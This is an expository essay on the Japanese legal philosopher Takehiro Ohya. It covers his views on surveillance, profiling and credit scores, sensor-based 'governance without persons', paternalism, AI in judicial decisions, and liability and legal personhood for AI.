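# Takehiro Ohya on AI, Legal Philosophy and Japanese AI Governance

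## Who is Takehiro Ohya, and what did he argue about freedom before he turned to AI?

Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕) is a Japanese legal philosopher and a professor at Keio University in Tokyo. Legal philosophers study what law, rights, persons and responsibility are, rather than how existing statutes apply. Ohya writes mostly in Japanese, and his main subject has been how information technology affects freedom. He has written two books on surveillance and liberty, and has sat on the government panels that drew up Japan's principles and guidelines for AI. His arguments about AI draw on views he formed earlier, when he was worried about security cameras and the early internet.

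Ohya took his law degree at the University of Tokyo in 1997 and stayed on for four years as a research fellow. He moved to Nagoya University in April 2001, became a full professor there in 2013 and joined Keio in October 2015, according to his Keio University staff page, *Ohya, Takehiro*, and other university records. At Tokyo he met Tatsuo Inoue, who taught legal philosophy, and learned that the field existed. He considered entering the civil service, but that would have meant giving up his research and working on only a narrow range of social issues. Ohya was first interested in the philosophy of language, but Inoue advised him to find a more specific topic that the public could follow and that might get him a job. He chose the social effects of the internet, which few people were studying in the 1990s. In Keio University's *Jurisprudence*, a 2019 profile, he says he chose it for "a very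 'external' reason", though he later saw that law and the internet are both artificial structures sustained by other people's actions. KAKEN's *大屋 雄裕 OHYA Takehiro*, his page in Japan's database of research grants, lists five projects between 2001 and 2017 that Inoue led and Ohya joined, although the two would later disagree over paternalism.

### What a legal philosopher does

Ohya (2018), in *自律・代理・信頼* ("Autonomy, Agency, Trust"), a talk at a symposium on human beings in an age of AI, warned his listeners not to bring him real legal problems, comparing this to asking a medical researcher who studies cancer cells to treat a child's cold. Most legal scholars start from a statute and argue about how it applies. In a 2024 interview with Suzuki, *法哲学の視点で AIを考える* ("Thinking about AI from the Standpoint of Legal Philosophy"), Ohya explained that the Supreme Court has the last word in that kind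 of work. Its reading applies even if nearly every scholar favours another.

Ohya uses human rights to illustrate how legal philosophers analyze concepts. An ordinary right comes with a duty, so a buyer who has not paid cannot insist that the seller hand over the goods. The holder of an ordinary right can also waive it or pass it to someone else. But people have human rights without first performing any duty, and they cannot give them away. Ohya therefore thinks it is better not to class human rights as rights at all, because discussions that do so tend to get stuck.

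This way of working suits technologies that don't exist yet. In the 2024 interview, Ohya said that people expected AGI, meaning AI that can solve varied problems its designers did not foresee, by 2040 or 2050. No statute covered AGI, so there was nothing to interpret. Somebody had to work out what kind of thing the law would be dealing with and what the law ought to be, and legal philosophers are free to argue about both. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can check the concepts against actual cases until AGI exists.

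### Radical conventionalism

As a research fellow at Tokyo, Ohya wrote a thesis entitled *Rule and Meaning*, which won an encouragement prize from the Japan Association of Legal Philosophy, according to Nagoya University's *Takehiro OHYA*. In it, he considers whether a legal text has one correct interpretation. His answer, called radical conventionalism (根元的規約主義), is that the words of a rule cannot fix in advance what follows from them. People create the meaning by agreement when they interpret the rule.

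According to radical conventionalism, the words of a rule don't settle even the cases that seem clear. A stock example from legal theory is a sign that bars vehicles from a park. If a child rides up on an electric scooter, most people would think that the sign already either covers scooters or doesn't, and that the park keeper has to find out which. A more cautious lawyer might call the scooter a borderline case but say that the sign at least settles the matter of lorries. For a radical conventionalist, even lorries are barred only because everyone happens to agree that they are.

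The thesis has consequences for constitutions. Jurists dispute whether the amendment clause in Japan's constitution can be used to amend itself. Some, including the constitutional scholar Kiyomiya, hold that such a change would need the backing of a higher norm. Matsumoto (2016), in *憲法改正規定の改正問題* ("The Problem of Amending the Amendment Clause"), places Ohya among those who think the change possible, and connects his position with radical conventionalism and the indeterminacy of meaning.

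This view fits awkwardly with what Ohya says elsewhere about law. In 2018, citing the American legal theorist Lon Fuller, he said that law can guide people only if they can understand its rules and are able to comply. That is hard to do if the meaning comes later. Ohya could probably reply that citizens need only a decent forecast of what other people will agree on, and that settled habits make such forecasts easy. That reply would work for lorries, but less well for a new technology, about which nobody has formed habits yet.

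### *What Is Freedom?* (2007)

Ohya's first book on surveillance, *Jiyū to wa nani ka* (*What Is Freedom?*), is subtitled "Surveillance Society and the Disappearance of the 'Individual'". His work in this area disputes an old assumption that the state is the greatest danger to a person's freedom and that constitutional rights are the main defence. He draws on the American constitutional scholar Lawrence Lessig, who distinguished four means of regulating people's behaviour in *Code* (1999): law, social norms, the market and architecture. Lessig uses "architecture" to mean the design of a physical or digital environment that limits what people can do without commanding them.

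Ohya took his example from Chubu International Airport, which he often used while teaching at Nagoya. He inspected every sofa in the international departure lobby and found no three seats in a row without an armrest between them. The designers had split rows of five into two, two and one, and rows of three into two and one, so nobody could lie flat. At Incheon airport in Seoul, the seats had no such breaks, and backpackers off early flights slept across them, as Ohya did himself. Chubu needed no notice or guard to stop people sleeping this way, and travellers who didn't want to lie down would hardly suspect that the design was deliberate.

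He compared the four means by asking how a city might keep homeless people from sleeping in a pedestrian underpass. It could pass a law and threaten punishment. It could try persuasion, backed by community disapproval. It could use the market by opening free shelters or subsidising cheap lodgings, since people would probably prefer a soft bed indoors. In the underpass from Shinjuku Station to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's offices, the city instead filled the recesses along the wall, where people used to sleep, with what it called artistic objects. People can break a law and then contest it in court, ignore persuasion, or turn down a shelter, but they have no way to disobey an object that fills the space where they slept.

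Ohya's account of how law controls conduct, which he credited in 2018 to Lessig and to his own 2007 book, explains why this should trouble a lawyer. When someone causes harm, the victim bears the loss unless someone steps in. Law shifts the loss afterwards, by making the person at fault pay damages or by spreading the cost through insurance. People can foresee this, so they take care or avoid the act altogether, and a rule about what happens after an accident also helps prevent accidents. This works only if people can predict the results of their acts and choose differently. Ohya calls this capacity self-determination, and in his view it explains why lawyers divide the world into persons and things. A company counts as a person because the law can ascribe a will and acts to it. A pet is a thing, and its owner is responsible for the damage it does, but no one is responsible for the damage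 a volcano does.

Control by architecture can work without most of this. The armrest stops both prudent and thoughtless travellers, and neither has to foresee a penalty.

Surveillance can also produce the self-controlled person on whom law depends. The standard example is the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell but the prisoners cannot tell when he is looking. They learn to behave as though he always is. For Ohya, law relies on the same process, in which people anticipate consequences and avoid the acts that would bring them. The threat to the individual comes when the watchers use what they learn to change people's surroundings so that the unwanted act is impossible. The critic Hiroki Azuma had made a similar distinction in essays of 2002 and 2003. Tabata (2026), in *21世紀の監視社会論* ("Theories of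 the Surveillance Society in the 21st Century"), explains that Azuma contrasted the panopticon, which trains the mind, with a form of power that steers people through their environment without training the mind. If most control took that form, law would depend little on people who can foresee consequences and answer for them, and the "individual" of Ohya's subtitle would gradually disappear.

The right to design a place, including its armrests, normally comes with owning it, and private parties can be owners as well as states. Ohya therefore counts large companies among the holders of power over individual freedom. He groups them with the churches of earlier times as "intermediary" organisations, which stand between the person and the state. In 2018 he added that voters can at least formally judge and replace a government, whereas an IT company answers to its shareholders and not to the users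 it affects.

The argument is strongest against design that people do not notice. Walls and locked doors have always limited what people can do, and the public has still been able to complain about them. Ohya easily worked out what the Shinjuku objects were for, and once people understand what a design is for, they can object to it. His worry has more force with software, which may be harder to understand than a wall.

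### *Freedom, or Else Happiness?* (2014)

Liberals have often defended freedom partly because it makes people happy. On this view, happiness differs between people and each person knows their own best, so the state should let people choose unless they harm others, which is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In his 2018 talk, Ohya called this the "marriage" of freedom and happiness and asked whether it would last. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has stressed how much people rely on mental shortcuts, such as sticking with whatever option is preselected or assuming without reason that a present trend will continue. If people choose badly by their own standards, somebody with enough information could perhaps make them happier by choosing for them. Ohya's second book, *Jiyū ka, samonakuba kōfuku ka* (*Freedom, or Else Happiness?*), takes its title from that dilemma.

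In it he offers three models of a future society. One is a new medievalism, a phrase the international relations scholar Hedley Bull used in the 1970s for a world in which states share authority with many overlapping bodies. The Church was such a body in the Middle Ages, and multinational companies could be such bodies now. This society lacks a single public power that stands above the groups and treats everyone alike, so a person's protection depends on which groups they belong to.

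The philosopher Bernard Williams mockingly named Government House utilitarianism after the residence of a colonial governor. Under it, an informed elite works out what will make the population happiest and arranges matters accordingly, while the population lives by simpler beliefs. The people may be perfectly content, but they have given up governing themselves and may not even know the principle by which others govern them.

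In another model, the hyper-panopticon, everyone watches everyone else equally, including the state, so rulers and ruled alike lose their privacy. As Keio University reports his position, Ohya holds that if people must abandon the basic principles of modern society and choose among these models, the hyper-panopticon is the only acceptable one, "however unpleasant", because it alone satisfies justice understood as universal equality. His 2018 remarks on Bentham help explain the choice. Bentham wanted the guards to be watched too, and assigned this to what he called the public opinion tribunal, because citizens cannot switch to a rival state the way customers switch businesses. Ohya said that where rulers claim to know what the people want and nobody can inspect the rulers, the arrangement lacks "reversibility", meaning that watcher and watched can never change places.

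Tabata mentions others who had imagined something similar. In the 1990s the science fiction writer David Brin described a society transparent to rulers and ruled alike, and in 2004 Jeffrey Rosen coined "omnipticon" for the watching of everyone by everyone. Tabata observes that writers who welcome such a world usually avoid the word "surveillance". Ohya uses it, and he bases his argument on fairness while conceding that people would dislike the result.

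But equal exposure may not make people equal. If a shopkeeper and a tax office could read each other's files, the office could open an investigation, while the shopkeeper could write to a newspaper. Ohya himself told Keio University in 2019 that information now moves faster than any individual can process. This makes the problem worse, because universal visibility would then mainly benefit those with the staff and computers to use it. Bentham's tribunal is a partial answer, because citizens who watch and vote together can remove a government, but it gives them much less power over a company whose directors they do not elect.

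Mill feared that majorities would force their morals on everyone else, and Ohya illustrated this fear with the persecution of LGBT people. A society in which everyone sees everything would also give such a majority evidence against the people it wanted to persecute. Ohya's best defence would be that the same minority might fare worse under rulers it could not see. This is plausible when the threat comes from a government, but much less so when it comes from neighbours.

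### Is the individual worth saving?

Kaoru Ando, another legal philosopher, raised a more basic objection in *Hōtetsugaku to hōtetsugaku no taiwa* (*A Dialogue between Legal Philosophy and Legal Philosophy*, 2017), a book of exchanges between the two. Ando argues that groups exist and cannot be reduced to their members, and even that only groups exist, the individual being one itself. This challenges the basis of Ohya's worry about surveillance. If a person is one group among many, the law has no obvious reason to favour that group, and showing that its disappearance is a loss would take a separate argument. Ohya responded by discussing the individual as an indivisible being and the privileged place that law gives it.

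Ohya's position in December 2018 left more room for revision. He said that the "individual" of modern law had never been the same thing as a single human being. The law's standard person was a man of property who represented a household, with his wife and children under his protection and control, so the supposed individual was really a small corporation that the law had created. Ando's claim is different and stronger. Still, if law constructed its individuals, the case for keeping them as they are has to rest on their usefulness, and lawyers could in principle construct them differently.

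By 2017 Ohya was publishing on AI, and in 2020 he co-edited two volumes on the subject, *AI to shakai to hō* (*AI, Society and Law*) and *Jinkō chinō to ningen, shakai* (*Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society*).

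## What does Ohya think happens to the individual when machines profile people and make decisions?

Profiling means predicting a person's traits or conduct from correlations in data about many people. If people who rarely move house tend to repay their loans, a lender can use an applicant's address history to guess whether the applicant will repay. In 2019 Ohya, who has written books on surveillance, largely defended profiling by private firms and objected mainly to its use by the state.

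### Credit scores

His example was Zhima Credit, a scoring service that the Chinese company Alibaba launched in 2015 alongside its payment app. Ohya (2019), in *個人信用スコアの社会的意義* ("The Social Significance of Personal Credit Scores"), explains that users see a score between 350 and 950 and a chart covering five areas: personal background, record of keeping contracts, spending habits, social contacts and credit history. The app doesn't show how any particular fact affects the score, but it does suggest ways to raise it, such as paying the water bill on time or sending in a photograph to prove they own a car.

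The service dealt with a real problem. Chinese libraries used to demand deposits from borrowers, and hospitals from patients, because they could not tell who would return the book or pay the bill. This treated honest people as likely cheats, and some patients could not afford the deposit. The older European remedy was for the state to identify untrustworthy people and warn everyone else. In *Les Misérables*, every inn turns Jean Valjean away after he leaves prison because the authorities have sent word ahead. With a score, people can use their own record to show that they are reliable.

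Ohya considers profiling fairer than requiring the same deposit from everyone. Justice requires treating like cases alike, which implies treating unlike cases differently, and a blanket deposit ignores the difference between reliable and unreliable people. Insurers and credit card companies already sort customers by risk, and he doesn't think disliking this is much of an argument against it. Some people will score badly through no fault of their own, such as those whose disabilities prevent them from earning. Ohya thinks the government should help them, and that a lender has no duty to ignore the risk.

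He also expects competition to get rid of foolish criteria. An employer who judges staff by blood type or star sign will waste good people and fall behind rivals. But competition does not remove what he calls "rational discrimination". Black Americans have lower average incomes than white Americans because of past injustice, so a bank can reduce its risk by treating race as a warning sign. The applicant isn't to blame for that history, but going to another bank won't help because every bank has the same incentive. Banning the use of race may not help either, because American neighbourhoods are so segregated that a postcode can serve as a proxy for race.

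So Ohya wants competition law to keep rival scoring services in the market, and public rules on the use of suspect attributes such as race. He thinks firms should have to show that they do not discriminate, but he does not ask them to publish every detail of how they use data. They could prove that their results are neutral on those attributes, disclose how they use data in general, or submit to an outside auditor who keeps their secrets.

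Ohya is much stricter with the state, because nobody can leave it for a competitor. If a government merges private scores with its own identity records, a low score follows the person everywhere. The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann coined the term "digital Leninism" in 2016 for Xi Jinping's use of technology to strengthen party control, and Ohya gave his own reason why the name fits. Marx expected impoverished workers to want a revolution. Lenin found that many Russian workers did not, and claimed that a vanguard party knew what they ought to want and could act for them. A state that scores its citizens to push them towards approved conduct likewise decides in advance what they should want. In Ohya's view, this contradicts the modern principle that citizens are equals who run their own lives, and it differs even from his hyper-panopticon, where the rulers are exposed too.

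When Ohya wrote, China had no single national score, though its government had published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020. In 2018 it had announced bans of up to a year from trains and planes for people guilty of offences such as smoking on board. Ohya concluded that no state should build a unified system, and that even milder official uses of big data need tighter limits and more openness than private ones.

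The line between firms and the state is harder to maintain than this suggests. In his 2024 interview with Suzuki, Ohya described how Alibaba's score began as a way to set interest rates within the group. It spread to libraries, hospitals and many other institutions without a government imposing it, because it appeared on a phone screen and anyone could ask to see it. A person with a low score could in theory use another service, but that would help little if the local hospital checked only Alibaba's score. Ohya said in the same interview that scores become dangerous once access to public services depends on them, since they shut out people at the bottom. Competition law, his 2019 remedy, would work only if the institutions that rely on scores accepted several different ones.

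### Bundles of attributes

Ohya moved the theoretical side of the subject from the credit-score paper to "Profiling, Reasons, Personhood", a chapter in the 2020 volume *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society*. There he replied to the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, who had written in 2017 about AI and "respect for the individual", a phrase that echoes Article 13 of Japan's constitution. Yamamoto worries that profilers see people only as bundles of attributes, and may lose sight of a person's ability to think again and act differently from others who share those attributes, perhaps even against their own interests. Ohya later called his reply "somewhat critical".

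Yokota (2019), reviewing Yamamoto's edited book *AI to kenpō* (*AI and the Constitution*, 2018), reports that Yamamoto wants to reconcile AI with constitutional principles rather than ban it, and thinks that good use of it could advance those principles. Yamamoto also thinks a constitution obliges the state to step in and protect constitutional principles in the market, contrary to the common view that it only restrains the state. This gives him a reason to worry about a private lender's profiling even where there is plenty of competition.

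One reply, drawn from Ohya's 2019 argument, is that lenders have always judged people by their attributes. A bank manager who looked at an applicant's suit and accent was doing the same, with worse information than a machine has. If the choice is between a crude guess and a careful one, respect for the individual seems to favour the careful one.

But the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't specify which similarities matter. Suppose one borrower misses three payments because she is in hospital and another because he never meant to pay. If the lender's data covers only the payments, the two count as alike and get the same score. A manager who met them both could hear her explanation and decide that it mattered. Yamamoto's worry is strongest in cases like this, where the person has something relevant to say and nobody will ask. Such cases may be common in hiring. Takano, Bain and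 colleagues (2026), in *人材評価における AI プロファイリングの活用* ("Using AI Profiling in Evaluating Personnel"), report that Japanese employers use AI widely in personnel work, but that there is still little discussion of how to govern it.

### Governance without persons

People scored by lenders still make decisions, such as whether to pay a bill. In *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and Governance without Persons"), Ohya (2021) considers systems that need no decision from the people they serve. "Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's name, adopted in a January 2016 science plan, for a future society that merges cyberspace with the physical world. Ohya thinks it describes a new method of governing, though critics have called it a buzzword or merely an answer to Germany's "Industrie 4.0".

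Ohya begins with industrial society, which made the production of goods efficient, and the information society, which let news and music travel without paper or discs. Goods and information were still connected by people, who are unreliable. Convenience-store clerks, for example, used to press a key to record each customer's apparent age and sex so that the chain could see who was buying a new chocolate. Ohya reports that clerks had been entering him as a man in his forties for about twenty years. People can also fail to act on the information they receive. A car's navigation system can suggest a way around a traffic jam, but the driver may not notice or may not want to take an unfamiliar road.

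In Society 5.0, sensors replace the clerk's key, AI works out what would be best across the whole system, and robotics carries it out, for example in a car that takes the detour by itself. Ohya's main example is a domestic air-conditioner. People once set how cold the air should be and had to adjust it if the sun came in. Later they chose a room temperature and a sensor did the adjusting. Newer models measure the skin temperature and movements of the people in the room and estimate whether they are comfortable, so nobody has to ask for anything. This is useful for babies, sick people who can't work the controls, and elderly people who may not notice the heat until they have heatstroke.

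Such a system still needs people, but only as things to measure. Their deliberate instructions would only make it less accurate, because someone can demand a temperature of 16 degrees for no good reason but can't choose whether to get goose pimples. Ohya calls this kind of control "governance without persons" (人格なき統治), because it works by sensing people's states and does not depend on their deliberate acts. It goes further than the armrests at Chubu airport, which did not respond to how travellers felt.

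Ohya accepts that this would save energy, ease congestion and help a society keep going during a pandemic, but he then asks what would be lost.

One loss is the noble lie, a falsehood told for a good purpose. In Ohya's version of a story about a noodle shop, a poor mother orders a single bowl for her child and says she isn't hungry, but the shop's smart speaker announces that she is and recommends a hot meal. Sensors that detect her hunger would also expose a poisoner who claims to be too full to share the poisoned cake. But people sometimes show dignity by keeping up a pretence that leaves them worse off, and Ohya doubts they could do so in a room full of sensors.

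Another is leniency. Ohya describes a Chinese system in which cameras catch pedestrians crossing on red, match their faces to police records and display their names and photographs in the street. The fine is reportedly only a few hundred yen. Ordinary criminal law needs heavier penalties because the police miss most offences, and heavy penalties call for careful procedure. A state that catches everyone can punish lightly and do without much of that procedure. But it might also punish someone who has just crossed and turns back against the light to help an old man who has fallen, whom a police officer would let go. Japanese law has formal defences for some such cases, and officials also quietly decline to enforce many petty offences. Ohya thinks legislators have relied on this discretion all along.

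Civil disobedience, meaning open lawbreaking to protest an unjust law, would become impossible if machines carried out every order. Ohya recalls the Greek myth in which the king of Troy orders a servant to kill the infant Paris, and the servant leaves him on a mountain instead. The servant could spare the child only because the king needed him to carry out the order.

Ohya uses this to explain why official documents on AI talk so much about putting humans at the centre. When people make and enforce the rules, some humanity comes in without anyone planning it. If no person takes part in enforcement, designers have to deliberately build in human values from the start.

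This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his early work. If people create a rule's meaning only when they interpret it, as his radical conventionalism holds, a designer can't list in advance every case that calls for mercy. The programmer may remember the fallen old man and forget the driver who jumps a light to let an ambulance through. Ohya seems aware of the difficulty, since he ends by asking whether people believe they can design a perfect system or would rather make up for its faults through individual judgment. An obvious compromise is to deliberately leave some decisions to people, with an off switch on the air-conditioner and an officer who reviews each fine, though each decision left to people loses some of the efficiency that made the system attractive.

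### Who is wise enough to interfere?

Ohya takes medicine for high blood pressure. He imagines a vending machine that has this information and won't sell him salty soup. He asks why it shouldn't do this, since the refusal limits his choices today but may let him live longer and have more choices overall.

Inoue, Ohya's former teacher, objects on liberal grounds that paternalism, interference with people for their own good, assumes the state is wiser and morally better than its citizens. In 2016, replying to Ohya's criticism, he added that a paternalist would need great ability and resources, and enough commitment to other people's happiness to bear heavy burdens for it. In his view, nobody meets these requirements, because there are no privileged beings free of human frailty.

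Ohya thinks Inoue's argument fails even without AI, because groups can reach better decisions than individuals, and anyone who denies this gives up an important argument for democracy. AI weakens Inoue's argument further. That argument depends on everyone sharing the same human weaknesses, but an automated system could gather and analyse information far more accurately than any official, without getting tired. Ohya wrote in 2021 that, with AI improving daily, it would be reckless to keep relying on the old objection that whoever interferes knows no better.

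He is right about knowledge, but Inoue also asked for commitment. A vending machine with access to Ohya's blood pressure data could serve his health, or it could serve a company that earns more from coffee than from soup. Better AI doesn't settle which it serves, or what happiness is. Ohya points out that the case for interference depends on whether happiness means a person's objective interests or getting what they choose. If it means getting what they choose, a machine that overrules the choice has failed, however much data it has.

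Ohya is still not a paternalist. He ended the credit-score paper by warning that careless arguments for paternalism could lead to the death of democracy. He wants a better reason to resist it, and he illustrates the problem with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), where the Savage rejects a comfortable society and claims "the right to be unhappy". The problem is why anyone should want such a right. Kaoru Ando has argued that law could treat people as "human animals" that respond to stimuli, without regarding them as persons.

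Ohya's paper gives no complete answer. It closes with a passage from the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who in 1819 asked governments to be just and leave people responsible for their own happiness. But Ohya does offer parts of an answer. In 2019 he objected that a ruler who decides what citizens should want does not treat them as equals, even if the ruler is always right. He also argued in 2021 that human imperfection is a source of change, because people find uses for old laws that nobody foresaw. This is probably the stronger argument against a capable machine, because a system that gives everyone what is best by today's standards would have little way of detecting that those standards were wrong. People who insist on choosing badly may sometimes be the first to show it. The argument gives less support to the man who just wants soup. His claim rests on the idea that his life is his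 own to run, which Ohya clearly believes but has not proved.

### Which decisions to hand over

In the 2024 interview, Ohya said that people now face too many decisions and should let AI make the less important ones so that they can concentrate on the rest. A doctor who looks at thousands of X-rays a day gets tired and misses things. If AI first removes the images that are clearly normal, the doctor can give the others proper attention.

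He also approved of local governments that use AI to allocate nursery places. Families get points under published criteria, such as being a single parent or having a job, and those with the most points have priority. Finding the allocation that best satisfies everyone's preferences took several employees days, but takes a computer very little time. The council decides what matters when it sets the points, before the computer runs, so this is a modest example of putting values in at the design stage.

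Criminal sentencing is different because judges have discretion. Ohya understood that Japanese courts already had a system for finding similar past cases and showing the usual range of sentences. But every case has facts that the system leaves out, and the sentence should reflect them. He said AI can assist as long as a human makes the final decision.

He was less sure about tax. Japan's National Tax Agency uses AI to pick out returns that may involve evasion. If the system takes account of a taxpayer's occupation, this may well be the rational kind of discrimination he described in 2019, since some occupations offer more chances to hide income. By his own standard, the state should be more open than a bank about how it uses data, because taxpayers cannot go elsewhere, but publishing the criteria would help evaders. An outside auditor sworn to secrecy, which he proposed for private firms,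 might work better here than full publication.

The X-ray example differs from the nursery one, where the allocation follows from fixed rules and a parent can check the points. There is no such rule for what a healthy lung looks like, and if the AI wrongly clears an image, no doctor will see it. The arrangement is safe only if someone keeps checking a sample of the images the AI has cleared.

### Reasons and causes

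Ohya also argues for keeping judges by distinguishing the cause that produces a judgment from the reason that justifies it, an argument he developed in a 2006 book on legal interpretation. Suppose a judge dislikes a claimant who was rude in court, and then dismisses the claim as filed too late. The rudeness may have caused the dismissal, but the expired time limit is a good reason for it whatever the judge was feeling. When the law requires judges to give reasons, they must justify their decisions, not recount the mental states that led to them.

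He returned to this in "AI and Judiciary Decisions", his chapter in *Human-Centered AI* (eds. Régis, Denis et al., 2024), which has a section titled "Deep Learning and Lack of Reason". Ohya summarizes the argument in *AGI と社会と人類と* ("AGI, Society and Humankind", 2024). Researchers on "explainable AI" try to show why a system produced a given output, but often they only trace the causes, such as which inputs mattered most. For example, telling a defendant that his postcode added two years to his sentence explains the sentence without justifying it.

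The best judges also change the standard itself. American courts long accepted separate schools for Black and white children under the principle of "separate but equal", which the Supreme Court had approved in 1896. Courts therefore asked whether the schools were equally good. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that separating children by race was itself unlawful. A system that predicted rulings from earlier ones would have been unlikely to reach that decision.

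In 2024, Ohya said that AI could not do this "at least at present" and that the task might remain with humans for the time being. He added that if AI came to create values of its own, as the artist Hideki Nakazawa hopes it will in art, humans and AGI would no longer differ in giving reasons. His limit therefore depends on what AI can do, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

In *Judicial Decision-Making and Explainable AI (XAI)*, a study of Japanese courts, Yamada concludes that AI can contribute only a limited amount to judging while it remains hard to explain and interpret. Ohya thinks even a perfect explanation of the causes would not be enough. Paar (2026) goes further than both, arguing that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible, so improving AI will not produce an acceptable AI judge unless societies rethink what courts are for.

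Ohya's distinction between reasons and causes can also be used against him. If a reason need not describe how the judge reached the decision, then it shouldn't matter that a language model reached it through statistics. A model that writes a sound legal justification has supplied what the rude claimant's judge supplied. Ohya could reply that a judge also has to answer for the justification. That reply is sensible, but it relies on a claim about responsibility that the distinction doesn't establish.

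### Training the next lawyers

In the same 2024 paper, Ohya raised the more practical worry that if AGI takes over most routine legal work, beginners will have no simple work to learn from. Lawyers learn much of their craft by copying. Japanese statutes have two words for "and", *oyobi* and *narabini*, with different uses, and most students pick up the difference from reading rather than from being taught. A new lawyer reviews simple contracts, a senior colleague corrects them, and harder ones follow. Software could already handle some simple contracts in 2024.

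He suggests teaching the higher skills directly. After photography removed much of the demand for accurate likenesses, painters turned to other aims, and according to Nakazawa, contemporary artists do not learn to criticise and renew artistic values by copying old works. Law schools would need an equivalent way of teaching by about 2045, the date Ohya used in 2024 for the arrival of usable AGI. He doesn't say what it would look like. The old method might also survive as an exercise, much as children still learn arithmetic although they own calculators. Students could review contracts purely for practice, but law firms or universities would have to pay for it because clients no longer would.

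The same problem affects the delegation he recommended in the interview. Radiologists learn to spot tumours partly by looking at a great many healthy lungs, and he would have the AI remove those images.

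## Who does Ohya hold responsible when AI causes harm, and could AI be a legal person?

Japanese law, like most legal systems, normally makes people pay for harm only if they were negligent, meaning they should have foreseen the danger and failed to avoid it. An AI system that keeps learning after its release may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. Ohya described this gap to a government panel in a memo of 2 February 2016, *自律と責任における顕教と密教* ("Exoteric and Esoteric Teachings on Autonomy and Responsibility"). If a self-driving car teaches itself a bad habit and hits a cyclist, the designer can say that she didn't intend the habit and couldn't have predicted it. The law could hold the person in the driver's seat responsible even while the car drives itself, but Ohya asked what use the AI would then be. In *AI and Law*, Ohya gives a medical example, in which an AI misses the shadow of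 a cancer on an X-ray and the doctor doesn't notice.

One way to fill the gap would be to make the machine a legal person, able to hold rights and duties, so that it could owe the victim damages. Ohya said one awkward consequence was that the machine might then need human rights, including a right to life, and he mentioned the AI in the manga *Ghost in the Shell* that applies for political asylum. He also said it was unclear whether punishment would mean anything to a machine that did not suffer or fear death.

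### A rule for sharing losses

Ohya thought the gap was smaller than it looked, because the law already deals with actors that have no minds. A company, for example, can sign contracts and owe damages. Ohya and Kaoru Andō debated what a company is in a law journal in 2015. Andō holds that corporations really exist, while Ohya holds that their personhood is a legal fiction that lawmakers assign for policy reasons. The last part of Ohya's main reply in his 2017 book with Andō is titled "Personhood as Fiction".

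In the memo, Ohya pointed out that he and Andō agree that humans and corporations do not differ in kind. Andō, who counts each human being as a group, considers both equally real. For Ohya, both are persons because the law makes them so, and lawmakers could do the same for a machine if it were useful. This would be harder to justify under Andō's theory, since someone would first have to show that the machine really exists as an agent.

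Many Japanese civil lawyers think this old debate is over because its outcome makes no practical difference. Gotō (2020), in *続・法人学説の再定位* ("Repositioning Theories of the Corporation, Continued"), disagrees and returns to the German jurists Savigny and Gierke, who defended the fiction and reality theories respectively. There is some support for his view in the case of AI, because the choice of theory may affect whether a machine can be a legal person.

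Negligence has also come to depend less on the defendant's state of mind. Courts ask what she could have noticed and should have expected, whatever she actually noticed. A court can apply that test without examining her mind, so Ohya thought it could also apply to something with no inner life. He added that cognitive science had made it doubtful whether even humans perceive, decide and act in that order. Some areas of law impose strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Under Japan's statute on nuclear damage, a plant's operator has to compensate victims even if it was not careless.

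Ohya concluded that liability is best understood as a rule for deciding, after the event, who bears a loss, and that negligence is one condition such a rule can use. For example, lawmakers could make the manufacturers of delivery robots pay for every injury the robots cause, and the manufacturers could pass the cost on through prices. This view of liability fits his radical conventionalism, which holds that people settle a rule's meaning only when they apply it.

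This is a good answer for the injured cyclist, who mostly needs someone to pay her hospital bill. It also makes legal personhood for the machine less urgent, because strict liability for manufacturers gives victims someone to claim from without creating a new legal person. A robot with no assets could not pay her damages even if it were held liable.

### What lawyers know and the public believes

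Ohya was worried about a political difficulty. His title borrows a Buddhist distinction between exoteric teaching, open to everyone, and esoteric teaching, for initiates. The law's public teaching is that people are responsible for what they freely choose, while lawyers privately work with something closer to a scheme for distributing losses.

Corporations have not exposed the difference because, until now, they have always acted through people. When a company does wrong, a director can bow in apology. Ohya observed that people often refuse to accept that only the organisation is responsible, and want the individual involved to apologise. Some try to sue a public official personally when the law requires them to claim against the state. An accident caused by a learning machine might leave nobody to blame in this way, and the public would then see that the law doesn't work as they had believed.

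Ohya feared that the law would lose legitimacy as a result. Courts depend on most people obeying them willingly. He quoted Brian Tamanaha, an American legal scholar who studies law in developing countries, on how citizens don't respect law they find obscure or foreign, or that they think favours one group. People accept results they can't be sure are right because they take part in governing themselves. Ohya suggested that if they stopped seeing the law as theirs, they might turn against the machines as the Luddites did.

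He returned to the subject in "Robots, AI and the Self-Determining Individual", a chapter in *Robotto, AI to hō* (*Robots, AI and the Law*). Shishido, Kudō and colleagues (2018) explain in the book's introduction that Ohya treats the chain from will to act to responsibility as a fiction that law has relied on until now. The chapter's last section discusses the prospect of a society without persons, and three years later Ohya published a paper on governance without persons.

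The memo contains no evidence about how the public would react to AI, and strict liability for nuclear accidents already departs from the public teaching without having destroyed trust in the courts. Ohya could answer that angry people can blame a power company's directors. If so, the danger is greatest where a machine decides without any human involvement, and lawmakers could reduce it by requiring every company that uses such a machine to name someone who will answer for it in public. Like the bowing director, that person might satisfy people even if the role is partly for show.

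### Essential and instrumental personhood

By 2024 Ohya thought that discussions of AI as a legal person confused two kinds of argument. His paper on AGI that year distinguished essential personhood (本質的人格性), which a being is owed because of its properties, from instrumental personhood (手段的人格性), which the law grants because doing so is useful to society.

Essential personhood holds whatever the consequences. If dogs have a right not to suffer because they can feel pain, people must respect it even if this makes farming impossible. The law grants instrumental personhood only for its consequences. Several investors could run a business together without forming a company, but a company is more stable and can outlast them, so the law lets them create one.

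His most extreme example is the estate of someone who dies in Japan with no known heir. If the property had no owner, the first person to reach the furniture could take it, but would have to give it back if an heir turned up later. To avoid this, the Civil Code automatically turns the estate into a corporation, which a liquidator manages. If an heir appears, the law treats the corporation as never having existed. The estate is a legal person even though it consists only of property and, unlike an ordinary company, has no people inside it whose thoughts and actions can pass for its own.

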